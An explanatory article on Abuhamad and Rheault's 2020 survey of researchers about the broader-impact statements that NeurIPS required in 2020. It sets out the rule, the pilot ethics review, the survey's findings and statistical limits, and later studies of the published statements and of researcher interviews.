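# Abuhamad and Rheault's 2020 survey of researchers on NeurIPS's first broader-impact statements

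## What NeurIPS asked of authors in 2020

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a leading yearly conference on machine learning. In 2020 its organisers began requiring every submitted paper to include a broader-impact statement, a section on the ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. Researchers were arguing about the rule within days. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers about how they had written their statements and what they thought of the exercise. A year later the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist.

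The rule affected many researchers because the conference was so large. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, puts submissions that year at 9,467, of which NeurIPS accepted 1,899, about one in five. Some 22,000 people attended the online meeting, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020). Earlier conferences had held workshops on the social effects of machine learning, which researchers with no interest in the subject could skip, but the new requirement applied to them too.

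### The terms of the rule

The program chairs, who set the submission rules and make the final decisions on papers, announced the requirement in February 2020. To provide "a balanced perspective", NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to describe the "potential broader impact of their work", including its ethics and possible future effects on society, and to discuss both good and bad outcomes. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) quotes a companion announcement in which the organisers said researchers should consider nefarious uses and the consequences of failure as well as beneficial products.

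Submissions could have up to eight pages of content. The statement went on extra pages that did not count towards this limit.

In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) let those whose work was very theoretical, or too general for any particular application, opt out of discussing impacts. An opt-out statement could say that the discussion was "not applicable" or use a sentence NeurIPS supplied, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For other papers, the organisers suggested that authors name a positive impact, then possible negative consequences, then what might happen if the system failed.

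The organisers were less consistent about when authors had to supply the text. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to protect the anonymity of the review. But the organisers' answers to authors' questions asked for the section in the submission itself. Enforcement was lenient. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who did not publish at the conference, quotes the program chairs' report on the review process in her blog post *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020). About 9% of submissions had no such section, and the chairs rejected none of them for the omission. They intended to insist on it only for the final versions of accepted papers. Most submissions had a section of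 about 100 words.

### Rejection and the ethics review

NeurIPS promised authors that it would not reject a submission solely on the basis of its broader-impact section. In the call for papers, however, the chairs reserved the right to reject a submission if the work itself raised "ethical considerations", whatever its scientific quality. Their examples were methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, or that have harm or injury as a primary purpose.

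The review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had separate questions on broader impact and ethical concerns. Reviewers first marked whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact (yes, no or only partially). They then marked whether the submission raised ethical concerns, but this answer was not to affect their score for the paper. If the area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, shared a concern, the paper could go to reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning.

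The ethics review was new to NeurIPS. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe the 2020 version as a pilot chaired by Iason Gabriel. According to the chairs' report, which Hullman quotes, the organisers recruited 22 ethics reviewers from fields such as AI policy and fairness. These reviewers looked only at papers that had both an ethical flag and strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers met both criteria, roughly one submission in 730. The conference rejected four and conditionally accepted seven; the chairs gave no outcome for the other two. Some of the seven needed a thorough revision of the broader-impact section, with a clearer discussion of risks and how to reduce them, while others needed changes such as removing a problematic dataset. Acceptance therefore depended on the statement for a few papers, but only after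 a reviewer had raised a concern about the submission.

The chairs judged the review a success but did not explain why the four papers were rejected. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, discussed this omission. Its author could imagine legitimate reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics or reliance on biased data, but saw only a fine line between those and rejecting a paper because one dislikes its questions or results.

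*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), which Abuhamad co-authored, wrongly states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The 2020 call for papers already allowed rejection on ethical grounds, Littman told VentureBeat that February that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers, and the chairs later reported four such rejections. All four papers had strong technical reviews, which suggests that ethical concerns were decisive, although technical reviewers took part in the decisions. Liu and colleagues probably confused a promise about the broader-impact section with one about ethics in general. According to Bengio and colleagues, the change in 2021 was that ethics reviewers took on every flagged paper, however slim its chances on technical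 grounds.

Hullman noticed that, with both rules in force, a candid statement might alert a reviewer to a problem the reviewer would otherwise have missed. The reviewer could then flag the paper, the ethics reviewers could recommend against it, and NeurIPS could still truthfully say that it had not rejected the paper solely for its statement. An author who knew of a risk that reviewers were unlikely to spot would therefore be slightly safer leaving it out. The danger turned out to be small, since thirteen papers went to ethics review, but authors writing statements for the June deadline could not have known that.

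### Precedents

By 2020, grant applicants in the United States had been writing about broader impacts for more than twenty years. In 1997 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, replaced its four review criteria with two: the intellectual merit of a proposal and its broader impacts (NSF, 1997). The second criterion, which the American Physical Society (2011) described as the more controversial, covers benefits such as education, wider participation in science and better scientific infrastructure. Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders' wording gives applicants little reason to mention harm, and the National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF policy, has since proposed renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits".

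The demand that authors discuss negative impacts came from within computing. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues first published *It's Time to Do Something* (2021) as a blog post in March 2018, through an academy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They complained that computer scientists habitually described only the benefits of their work, and compared this to medical researchers writing up a treatment without its side effects. They proposed that peer reviewers require every paper and grant proposal to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and that authors support their claims with citations. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage.

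Hecht and colleagues did not want conferences to reject papers for being harmful. If a paper seemed likely to do more harm than good, its authors should describe further research or policy that could change that. If nothing could, Hecht and colleagues would still publish the paper, but they wanted the profession to count a record of such projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion. They were stricter about grant proposals, because taxpayers have no duty to fund research that will hurt them.

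They also expected the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they advertise benefits, and that some harms, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs, had been obvious for years. This is a good answer for applied work. It is much weaker for a theorem whose authors advertise no social benefit, and NeurIPS in effect conceded this by letting authors opt out. To the objection that authors would copy stock phrases, they replied that even boilerplate would improve on papers that never considered harm.

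NeurIPS adopted the content of this proposal but enforced it less strictly. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist on rigour, but a NeurIPS reviewer could mark a statement inadequate without directly affecting whether the paper was accepted. Prunkl and colleagues compared the requirement with other kinds of oversight. In their comparison, "narrow" effects come from the research process itself, such as injury to a participant, and "broad" effects include those of later applications.

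| Mechanism | Research it covers | Effects | Good or bad | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement | All but very theoretical work | Broad | Both | Late |
| Institutional review boards | Studies of human subjects | Narrow | Both | Early |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | Late |
| Research funders | All | Broad | Mainly good | Early |

The timing is a handicap because NeurIPS authors wrote their statements after the research was over. A review board or a funder sees a project before it starts and can ask for a different design.

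### Official and unofficial guidance

The organisers gave authors little help with a kind of writing most had never attempted. Besides the model sentences, NeurIPS linked to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, a blog post by Hecht with suggestions for the 2020 statements, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one paper with an example of such a discussion. In his post, which Hullman quotes, Hecht advised reviewers to judge how rigorously authors disclosed their work's impacts, not the impacts themselves. He added that the NeurIPS leadership should probably settle the matter.

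The guide on that list, *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* by Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues, was explicitly unofficial. They compiled suggestions for authors, hoping that practice would, over time, teach machine-learning researchers something about the governance of technology and bring them closer to policymakers. The most detailed list of the rule's dangers, in the paper by Prunkl and colleagues, comes largely from people who had tried to make the rule work, since five of the guide's seven authors also wrote that paper.

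### The dispute over the rule

In VentureBeat, Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the requirement. She argued that machine-learning research moves into products so quickly that researchers ought to think about how others will use their work, and that those who would leave the question to ethics specialists misunderstand their own responsibility. Roger Grosse of Toronto's Vector Institute predicted that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues" and suggested asking the conference's corporate sponsors for statements instead. Joe Redmon, who created the object-detection system YOLO, replied to Grosse that he himself had given up computer-vision research because he feared what it could do.

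Commenters in an online forum thread, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), were divided along similar lines. One called the rule a small win because it signalled that safety matters, even if some papers only added filler. Another found it promising but worried that researchers without training or guidance would interpret the question in very different ways. A third dismissed the rule as political fashion.

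In February 2021, Prunkl and colleagues discussed the arguments for and against the rule in more detail. In favour of it, they argued that researchers know the technical limits of their own methods and so can see some applications and failures before anyone else. An early warning gives engineers time to work on a fix and legislators time to prepare a law before a product is in use. Writing the statements might also make researchers think about which projects to choose, and a large body of statements would show where researchers agree about risks.

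But they also listed many ways the rule could go wrong. Statements might be uninformative, biased or too speculative. A short compulsory section could trivialise ethics by suggesting that anyone can predict the consequences of research in a few lines, when even social scientists who specialise in this find it hard. Researchers might come to resent writing the statements, and then responsible research in general. A statement that left out the worst risks might falsely reassure readers. Employers added to these risks, since companies have commercial and legal reasons to prefer that their staff write about minor harms.

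Their best evidence on expertise comes from a British experiment in which applicants for nanoscience research grants had to submit a register of their projects' risks, including environmental and societal ones. Richard Owen and Nicola Goldberg studied the applicants and found that very few addressed environmental impacts and none addressed future societal impacts. Most wrote about small matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they explained that they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Although they work in a different field, NeurIPS authors faced a similar task with about as little preparation.

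To address these worries, Prunkl and colleagues wanted conference organisers to explain what the statements were for and how reviewers would assess them, and to provide examples, training and access to ethics experts. The guidance should not be too prescriptive, because very prescriptive instructions encourage boilerplate. To motivate authors, they suggested awarding prizes for good statements, encouraging people to cite them, and giving them a proper place in peer review, though reviewing them would add to the load on an already strained system. They also asked organisers or independent researchers to collect data on the quality of the statements and on what the community thought of the rule. Abuhamad and Rheault had by then gathered their 50 responses on the community's views.

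## What 50 researchers told the survey

In March 2020, within weeks of the program chairs' announcement, staff at Element AI, an artificial-intelligence company in Montreal, began discussing the new rule. Interest spread beyond the company, and Abuhamad and Rheault turned the discussion into an online questionnaire that anyone could answer.

Abuhamad and Rheault wanted to learn how researchers had worked out the implications of their research, how they had written the statement, and what they thought of having to write one. The survey mixed open and closed questions, with one part for people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS 2020 and another for people who had not. The pair circulated it through Slack channels, email lists and social media. Respondents were anonymous and gave their career stage, sector and subject area, but no demographic details. No institutional review board assessed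 the survey.

The results appeared at "Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research", a one-day online workshop at NeurIPS on 12 December 2020, co-hosted by the non-profit Partnership on AI. Two of the workshop's organisers had already taken part in the argument over the requirement. Carolyn Ashurst had co-written the unofficial guide for authors, and Deborah Raji had defended the requirement in VentureBeat. The organisers explain in the Partnership on AI's account of the day, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, that they chose long panel discussions because disagreement on the subject was not always productive on social media. They also accepted 15 papers.

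NeurIPS (2020) lists Abuhamad on the workshop's website as one of 30 program committee members. Authors had to leave their names off submissions so that reviewers would not know who wrote them. The call for papers invited surveys and reflections on that year's ethics process and set a four-page limit. That limit probably explains why the survey paper has many percentages and few counts, but Abuhamad and Rheault put the questions and responses online for others to use.

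Abuhamad and Rheault had only 17 days to include authors' reactions to the conference's decisions, since NeurIPS notified authors on 25 September and the workshop's deadline was 12 October. Anyone who answered in that period was recalling a broader-impact section written for a 5 June deadline.

### Who answered

Of the 50 respondents, 37 (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS 2020 and 13 had not. Most called themselves academics (72%) or industry researchers (23.5%). Graduate students were the largest group by career stage, at 33%. Submitters worked mainly in deep learning and theory. The most common subjects among the others were deep learning and the social aspects of machine learning.

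Abuhamad and Rheault did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors in general, but later figures allow a rough comparison. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues classified the 1,898 papers in the conference's proceedings. Academics alone wrote 61%, industry researchers alone wrote 6%, and 32% had authors from both groups. Since these are shares of papers and the survey counted people, the survey's mix of sectors could be roughly representative.

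The respondents' research areas look less typical. Theory and social aspects of machine learning were among the leading subjects in the survey, but they were the primary areas of only 10% and 4% of accepted papers. Part of the difference may be because respondents could name several subjects, while Ashurst and colleagues counted one per paper. But if theorists were overrepresented, that would matter, because they had the most reason to find writing the statements pointless.

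### Writing the statement

Among submitters, 83.8% wrote the statement within their group of co-authors, without outside help. The great majority spent less than two hours on it, and almost half found it "not challenging" or "not challenging at all".

Authors may have found the statements quick and easy to write because they had little trouble foreseeing the consequences of their work, or because they did not try very hard. Several comments support the second explanation. One respondent admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it." Others regarded the statement as a "bureaucratic constraint" and did not take it seriously. Many also felt unqualified to judge the broader impact of their work, as Owen and Goldberg's nanoscience applicants had, but few had sought advice from anyone outside the author group.

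Theorists said their work was so far from any practical use that writing about its impact felt like speculation. If a paper proved that a learning algorithm needs fewer examples than anyone had thought, its authors would have to guess which products might use the algorithm, who would run them, and whether needing less data would change what those people did. Each guess would depend on the one before, and the proof would not help with any of them. NeurIPS let such authors opt out, but some respondents still wanted clearer guidance on when a statement applied.

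How hard researchers found the task also varied with career stage, but it did not appear to depend on whether they worked in a university or in industry.

### What submitters believed about the review

More than 75% of submitters believed that reviewers had not considered the statements at all. Almost 90% said it was unclear how reviewers would decide whether a statement was adequate. Even so, 43.2% were confident or very confident that their own statement met the requirement.

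Abuhamad and Rheault found this confidence surprising. If the percentages refer to the 37 submitters, about 33 found the assessment unclear and 16 were confident, so at least 12 of the 16 confident authors also found the assessment unclear. They may have assumed that the standard was low, or that nobody would apply one. Some may already have known that NeurIPS had accepted their paper.

The complaint about clarity was fair, because NeurIPS did not explain in its instructions to reviewers how much detail or evidence an adequate statement needed, or how to judge one that claimed an exemption.

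The belief that reviewers ignored the statements is harder to check, because the survey recorded what authors believed and only the reviewers could have said how carefully they read them. The review form covered the statements, and Prunkl and colleagues note that a few papers were accepted on the condition that their statements be revised, but an ordinary author would have seen no sign of this.

### Views on the framing

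All respondents, including those who had not submitted, could say whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement. A majority (56%) said it was not, and 44% said it was.

People could reject the framing for different reasons, so the 56% doesn't measure opposition to the rule. Some found the requirement "too broad" and may have wanted a narrower one. Others doubted that they were the right people to write about impact, and some plainly disliked the whole idea. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another complained of "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". A third called it "just another exercise in 'doing something'", perhaps alluding to the title of the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, and expected the statements to become a formality.

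Supporters of the framing tended to value reflecting on impact more than the written statement itself. One said that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Abuhamad and Rheault also report a general feeling that assessing impact is important, and uncertainty about who should do it and how. They give no figure for this, so it is probably their impression of the written answers.

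Mid-career researchers and early-career researchers with doctorates supported the framing more than students and senior researchers did. The groups are too small for this pattern to need an explanation. Graduate students were the largest group, at about 17, which leaves about 33 people across all the other career stages. If two or three of them had answered differently, the order could have changed.

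Opinion was divided in much the same way among academics and industry researchers, and among submitters and non-submitters. Researchers who listed theory as one of their subjects were equally split, which is unexpected given how many theorists found the exercise speculative. But some groups were so small that the survey could have missed quite large real differences. With only 13 non-submitters, for example, a single answer moves that group's result by almost eight percentage points.

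### How much the numbers can show

Several of the published percentages can't be shares of all 50 respondents, because one person in 50 is two percentage points and every share would be an even whole number. The text of the paper seldom gives the number of people behind a percentage, but readers can often calculate it. For example, 83.8% is 31 of the 37 submitters, and 43.2% is 16 of them.

The percentages for respondents from industry (23.5%) and graduate students (33%) do not correspond to whole numbers of people in either group, but they do match 12 and 17 people out of 51. Abuhamad and Rheault left the form open, so another response may have arrived while they were working. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

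Chance is a bigger problem. Suppose that the 50 respondents were a random sample of the research community. The share of the whole community that rejected the framing could still differ a good deal from 56%. A Wilson interval, a standard calculation that works well for small samples, gives a range of plausible values. For a sample share p among n people, the interval is

(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

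where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, meaning that about 95% of intervals calculated in this way from repeated random samples would contain the true share. With 28 people out of 50, p is 0.56 and the formula gives 0.556 ± 0.133, or about 42% to 69%. The community might have rejected the framing by more than two to one, or most of it might have approved. The survey cannot show which side had the majority.

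The same calculation for the other main results, with the counts inferred from the percentages, gives these ranges:

| Answer | Reported share | Likely count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement without outside help | 83.8% | 31 of 37 | 69% to 92% |
| Believed reviewers ignored the statements | Over 75% | 28 of 37 | 60% to 87% |
| Found the assessment unclear | Almost 90% | 33 of 37 | 75% to 96% |
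| Felt confident in their own statement | 43.2% | 16 of 37 | 29% to 59% |
| Rejected the framing | 56% | 28 of 50 | 42% to 69% |

The first three results are lopsided enough that chance alone would be unlikely to turn a minority into such a majority. But all five intervals are a best case, because they assume random sampling and this sample was not random. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) classes people recruited through social media or personal networks as a non-probability sample. AAPOR notes in *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022) that a margin of sampling error may be misleading for such samples, because people who opt in may differ from those who do not.

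It is hard to say which way self-selection skewed the answers. A disputed rule is likely to attract respondents who strongly like or dislike it, while people who wrote a short statement in June and forgot about it have little reason to respond. That would make the community look more divided than it was. The respondents may also have resembled one another. Abuhamad and Rheault sought views from their own company and thank its research group for taking part. Colleagues who had discussed the rule since March would not have formed their opinions independently. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

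### Effort and acceptance

Most respondents who spent less than an hour on their statement reported that NeurIPS had accepted their submissions. Abuhamad and Rheault took this as a sign that time spent on the statement "did not seem to have an impact".

Most respondents reported acceptances, so they are unlikely to be typical of researchers who submitted to NeurIPS, which turned down about four submissions in five. *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (Yuan, 2020) reports that 8,186 papers reached the reviewers, and even among those the acceptance rate was only about 23%.

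One explanation is that successful authors were keener to answer. If every researcher had submitted one paper, accepted authors would have had to be about four times as likely to respond as rejected ones to make up half the respondents. Another is that some respondents had submitted several papers. An author with four submissions, each with an independent one-in-five chance of acceptance, would have at least one accepted about 59% of the time. Researchers at strong laboratories also have better odds than average, and they may be easier to reach through professional mailing lists. All three factors could have contributed.

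A sample made up largely of accepted authors is poorly suited to detecting an effect on acceptance. If only accepted authors had answered, every group would show a 100% success rate, whether its members had spent ten minutes or ten hours on the statement. The survey also did not measure the papers' scientific quality. A strong theoretical paper with a one-line opt-out could easily be accepted while a weaker applied paper with a careful page on its risks was rejected, and we could not infer the value of that page from the outcome.

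NeurIPS had promised not to reject papers solely because of their broader-impact statements, so a better statement could rarely have changed the decision. More effort might still have made the statement more useful or led the authors to notice a risk they could reduce. Finding out would have required reading the statements or asking about later changes to the research.

Submitters who had sought outside help seemed to have fewer rejections. Abuhamad and Rheault warn that their sample may be too small for a conclusion. It is certainly too small, because at most six submitters had sought help, and one more rejection would have changed the group's rate by about 17 percentage points.

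### Proposals for the next round

Abuhamad and Rheault wrote their recommendations for the 2021 program chairs, in case the requirement continued. Their simplest and best-supported recommendation was to provide examples of broader-impact statements. When asked what would have helped them most, 92% of respondents chose examples. NeurIPS had provided very few, but Abuhamad and Rheault pointed out that each year's papers would add more.

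One respondent, though, saw a risk in examples. They expected the statements to become a formality because authors would be able to consult earlier papers for "inspiration". A collection of old statements could teach authors how to think about impact or supply phrases to copy, depending on whether the organisers chose the examples for their quality and explained what was good about them.

The second most popular request was for guidelines on when a statement is necessary and how to write one. Abuhamad and Rheault suggested that the unofficial guide by Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues could serve as a starting point.

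They also questioned whether a written statement was the best way to encourage ethical research. Resentment of the task might work against its purpose, though a conference that judges papers will naturally ask for more text. They asked the chairs to consider ways to limit the resentment, such as rewarding the best statements, which would also encourage the researchers who had found the exercise worthwhile. The survey supports this suggestion only indirectly, because the comments show that some people resented the task but not that a prize would have changed their minds.

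For researchers who felt unqualified, Abuhamad and Rheault recommended workshops to examine their work with people from other disciplines and backgrounds, who might notice effects the researchers had missed. Collaborators from other fields could also bring established methods. One is the theory of change, in which planners set out each step by which a project is supposed to lead to its intended result. Another is consequence scanning, in which a product team lists the intended and unintended consequences of what it is building. Both might help an applied researcher, but they offer less to a theorist with no particular product or result in view.

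Finally, Abuhamad and Rheault argued that researchers should not carry the responsibility alone, because conference organisers, institutions, funders and users also influence what happens to research. They proposed that several of these groups help assess its impact. This would address the complaints about both workload and expertise, but Abuhamad and Rheault did not say who would bring the groups together for thousands of papers a year.

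## How the survey compares with the statements and with later interviews

Most of the survey's respondents had written their broader-impact statements quickly, and some had taken little care over them. NeurIPS published the statements of accepted papers, so other researchers could compare the survey's findings with the statements themselves. Ashurst and colleagues measured every published statement, and Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed 300 of them in detail in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Later, two other groups interviewed computer scientists about how they considered the possible harms of their work.

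### Length and effort

Ashurst and colleagues extracted the broader-impact section from each of the 1,898 accepted papers and counted the words. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". NeurIPS had pointed authors to an example of 191 words, so they may have thought one paragraph was enough.

Such short texts are consistent with the survey, in which most submitters spent less than two hours on the statement and just under half spent less than one. But length is only a rough guide to effort, since an author can think for a long time before writing three sentences. The two studies also covered somewhat different texts, since the survey included rejected submissions, while Ashurst and colleagues measured the final versions of accepted papers, which authors had been able to revise.

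The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Much of the statement reports original research. To study misuse, Brown and colleagues monitored online forums where people discussed disinformation and malware, and consulted professional analysts about state-sponsored groups. The team saw no immediate threat from less skilled attackers, but expected language models to attract more malicious users as the models became more reliable.

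They also tested GPT-3 for bias. They gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and for 83% of them a male word was more likely to come next than a female one. In other tests, the model used words such as "terrorism" more often in text about Islam than about other religions. In a section on energy, they wrote that training the model took a lot of energy but using it took little, about 0.4 kilowatt-hours for 100 pages of text.

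According to Ashurst and colleagues, some of the paper's authors worked mainly on this ethical analysis. Few research groups could spare people for that, and few had a system with such obvious uses. The statement is a good example of what an author could do with unlimited pages, but it is weak evidence of what authors usually wrote under the rule.

### Theorists and opt-outs

To count opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was an attempt to discuss impact, and they labelled the other 361 by hand. Many were clear opt-outs, but 74 were ambiguous. Some authors, for example, implied that the requirement did not apply to them and then mentioned real-world applications. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185, or 10% of all papers. The ambiguity makes little difference to the result, since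 the share would have been about 7% if they had counted none of the 74 and about 11% if they had counted all of them.

Authors opted out in 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, but in only 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. This agrees with the survey, in which theorists said writing about impact felt like speculation.

Yet theorists attempted a statement in the other 75% of theory papers, although many could have opted out. Even with the opt-outs included, statements in theory papers averaged 117 words. Theorists as a group were evidently less dismissive than the survey's most quotable comments suggest. Some may still have found the task pointless and done it anyway, and a long explanation of why a theorem has no foreseeable impact would count as an attempt under the 60-word rule.

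In 27 of the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues sampled, authors wrote that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 30, they called the work theoretical but described possible or indirect effects. One group suggested that its results could help engineers design security tools that keep people's online activity from leaking private information.

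An excuse can be hard to distinguish from an honest admission of ignorance. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, examined 35 preprints of accepted papers before the conference and listed trends that concerned or encouraged them. Their concerning examples included a statement that both the work and its broader impact were theoretical, while their encouraging examples included a statement that the work was mainly theoretical, which made its impact "difficult to ascertain". The uncertainty is more explicit in the second statement, but the two are similar enough that another reader might have classified them differently.

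### Benefits and harms

Abuhamad and Rheault did not report what their respondents wrote about, so only the statements can show whether authors discussed harms as well as benefits. Ashurst and colleagues used WordNet, a database of related English words, to list synonyms for "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation". They counted how often these appeared in the statements without a negation such as "not". Positive words appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and negative words 3.6 times. Words for strengths appeared about twice as often as words for limitations (1.3 times against 0.6).

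Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a "crude proxy". An author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare probably means this as a benefit, but the sentence contains no synonym for "positive". The count of positive words can also be too high, because "positive" has technical meanings in machine learning, as in "false positive". An average of 4.6 positive words in 169 is about one word in 37, so the list of synonyms must have been broad. The difference between 4.6 and 3.6 would be weak evidence by itself.

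Nanayakkara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading the statements. Some authors discussed only benefits, and some said their work had no negative effects. Others described benefits at length and added a brief warning at the end, for example that any method of this kind could have military uses. Prunkl and colleagues worried that authors would write biased statements, and some did, although many discussed harms.

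To find out which subjects authors raised, Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements in random order and grouped similar passages into themes. They stopped at 300, when further statements were adding little, and then counted how many of the 300 contained each main theme.

| Subject | Statements (of 300) | Share | Usual emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 | 30% | Technical |
| Bias and fairness | 72 | 24% | Technical and social |
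| Robustness and reliability | 64 | 21% | Technical |
| Privacy | 58 | 19% | Social |
| Environment | 30 | 10% | Social |
| Labour | 19 | 6% | Social |

A margin of error is more meaningful here than it is for the survey because this was a random sample. The 95% Wilson interval for bias, for example, is about 20% to 29%. The readers' judgement is another source of error, since it was not always clear whether an author who wrote "bias" meant discrimination or a statistical property of an algorithm.

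Efficiency, the most common subject, is a standard goal of technical research. Some authors explained that a faster algorithm would save energy or let people with less computing power use it, but others treated speed as a benefit in itself. Boyarskaya and colleagues had also noticed authors confusing technical progress with social benefit, and thought some had written a sales pitch.

Authors seldom said what anyone should do about the harms they raised. They mentioned the environment in 30 statements but recommended ways to reduce environmental damage in only three. In 24% of the statements, authors indicated who should act on a recommendation, naming researchers, policymakers, and companies or engineers who might later use the work. Boyarskaya and colleagues objected to authors who blamed possible harm on careless engineers or malicious users and ignored what their own algorithms made possible.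 The survey's respondents were also unsure who should assess impact.

### Obstacles in companies and universities

The survey had only about 12 respondents from industry, too few to show much about how companies influence their researchers. Between June and August 2023, Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024). They identified four factors that affected how these researchers dealt with possible harm.

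Many of the 25 researchers in the later interviews believed that their research affected society only if it became part of a product, and they thought harder about harm when they expected this to happen. But they often did not know whether a product team would use their work, and they had little control over the work if one did. Several concluded that the product teams should be responsible for any harm.

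Company culture, which emphasized speed and the benefits of innovation, also discouraged participants from raising possible harms. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software worried that people would misuse it but kept quiet because their manager was excited about the project. Another participant said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made colleagues reluctant to raise harms with managers.

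Abuhamad and Rheault found no sign that industry researchers and academics differed in how hard the broader-impact statement was for them to write. This does not rule out pressure from employers, which can make a statement blander without making it harder to write.

Misunderstandings were a third factor. All but two of the 25 confused the effects of research on society with research integrity or the protection of people who take part in studies. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar mistake in interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American universities. Some of them relied on institutional review boards to catch harms to society, although these boards protect only research participants.

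The published statements show that authors read the 2020 requirement in very different ways. Ashurst and colleagues found that some discussed only effects on their technical field, while others considered only immediate effects or wrote about whether other researchers could reproduce their results. These differences may help explain why 43.2% of the survey's submitters felt confident in their statements when most found the assessment unclear, since researchers who misunderstand a requirement can easily be confident that they have met it.

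Finally, Deng and colleagues' participants lacked support. Some of their teams held formal meetings to think of a project's benefits but discussed its harms only in chance conversations. Researchers who talked to their company's lawyers struggled with the terminology. Conferences asked for impact statements but offered too little guidance. Some participants felt the requirement was a burden, as the survey's respondents had.

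Sixteen of the 25 said that they began thinking about the broader-impact statement only near a paper's deadline. The academics whom Do and colleagues interviewed likewise considered unintended consequences mainly when prompted by a grant application, review board or conference. Authors had good reason to start late in 2020 because NeurIPS announced the rule less than four months before the deadline. Researchers were still leaving impact statements until the end in 2023, when the statements were no longer new.

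### Examples and a template

In the survey, 92% of respondents said examples would have helped them most. Some of the academics who spoke to Do and colleagues also wanted model papers, along with guidelines and records of problems others had met. This support from later interviews is useful because the survey's sample was so unrepresentative. But two of the impact-assessment experts Deng and colleagues consulted feared that researchers would copy from a collection of completed assessments, as one survey respondent had predicted.

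Deng and colleagues offered a different kind of help, a template with 16 questions, which they revised through seven versions with the 25 researchers and 16 experts. Researchers first describe the project and its intended uses. They then list the people it might affect and its possible benefits and harms, considering separately what could go wrong through intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. Finally, they identify the most serious risks and what they or others can do about them.

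Fifteen research interns at one large company then had a week to apply the template to a current project. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, while most of the survey's submitters had spent no more than two hours on their statements. Fourteen interns said the template could help them draft a statement for a paper, and 12 said it had strengthened their conviction that they should consider harm. One intern, who was building technology for blind people, had assumed the project could do no harm but found unintended consequences and planned to change the design. Twelve interns were still at an early or middle stage of their projects, when such changes are easier to make.

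Even so, eight of the 15 did not agree that they would use the template again. Many found it too long, and an intern working on reinforcement learning theory said that most of the questions about impact did not apply. The test had no comparison group, and because the projects were confidential, Deng and colleagues did not assess the answers. The test therefore can't show that the template leads to better statements.

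### Sincerity and changes to research

Nobody can tell from a published statement whether its author was sincere. The quality of the writing may not reflect how willingly the author wrote it or how much they worried about the work. The text also seldom shows whether writing it changed the author's plans. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it too early to judge this in 2021 and suggested interviewing researchers.

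Abuhamad and Rheault's survey let them ask researchers directly about their motives and plans, and its anonymity probably encouraged frank answers. But because the respondents were all volunteers, Abuhamad and Rheault could not show how common indifference to the task was. They also had no way to track what respondents did in their next projects.

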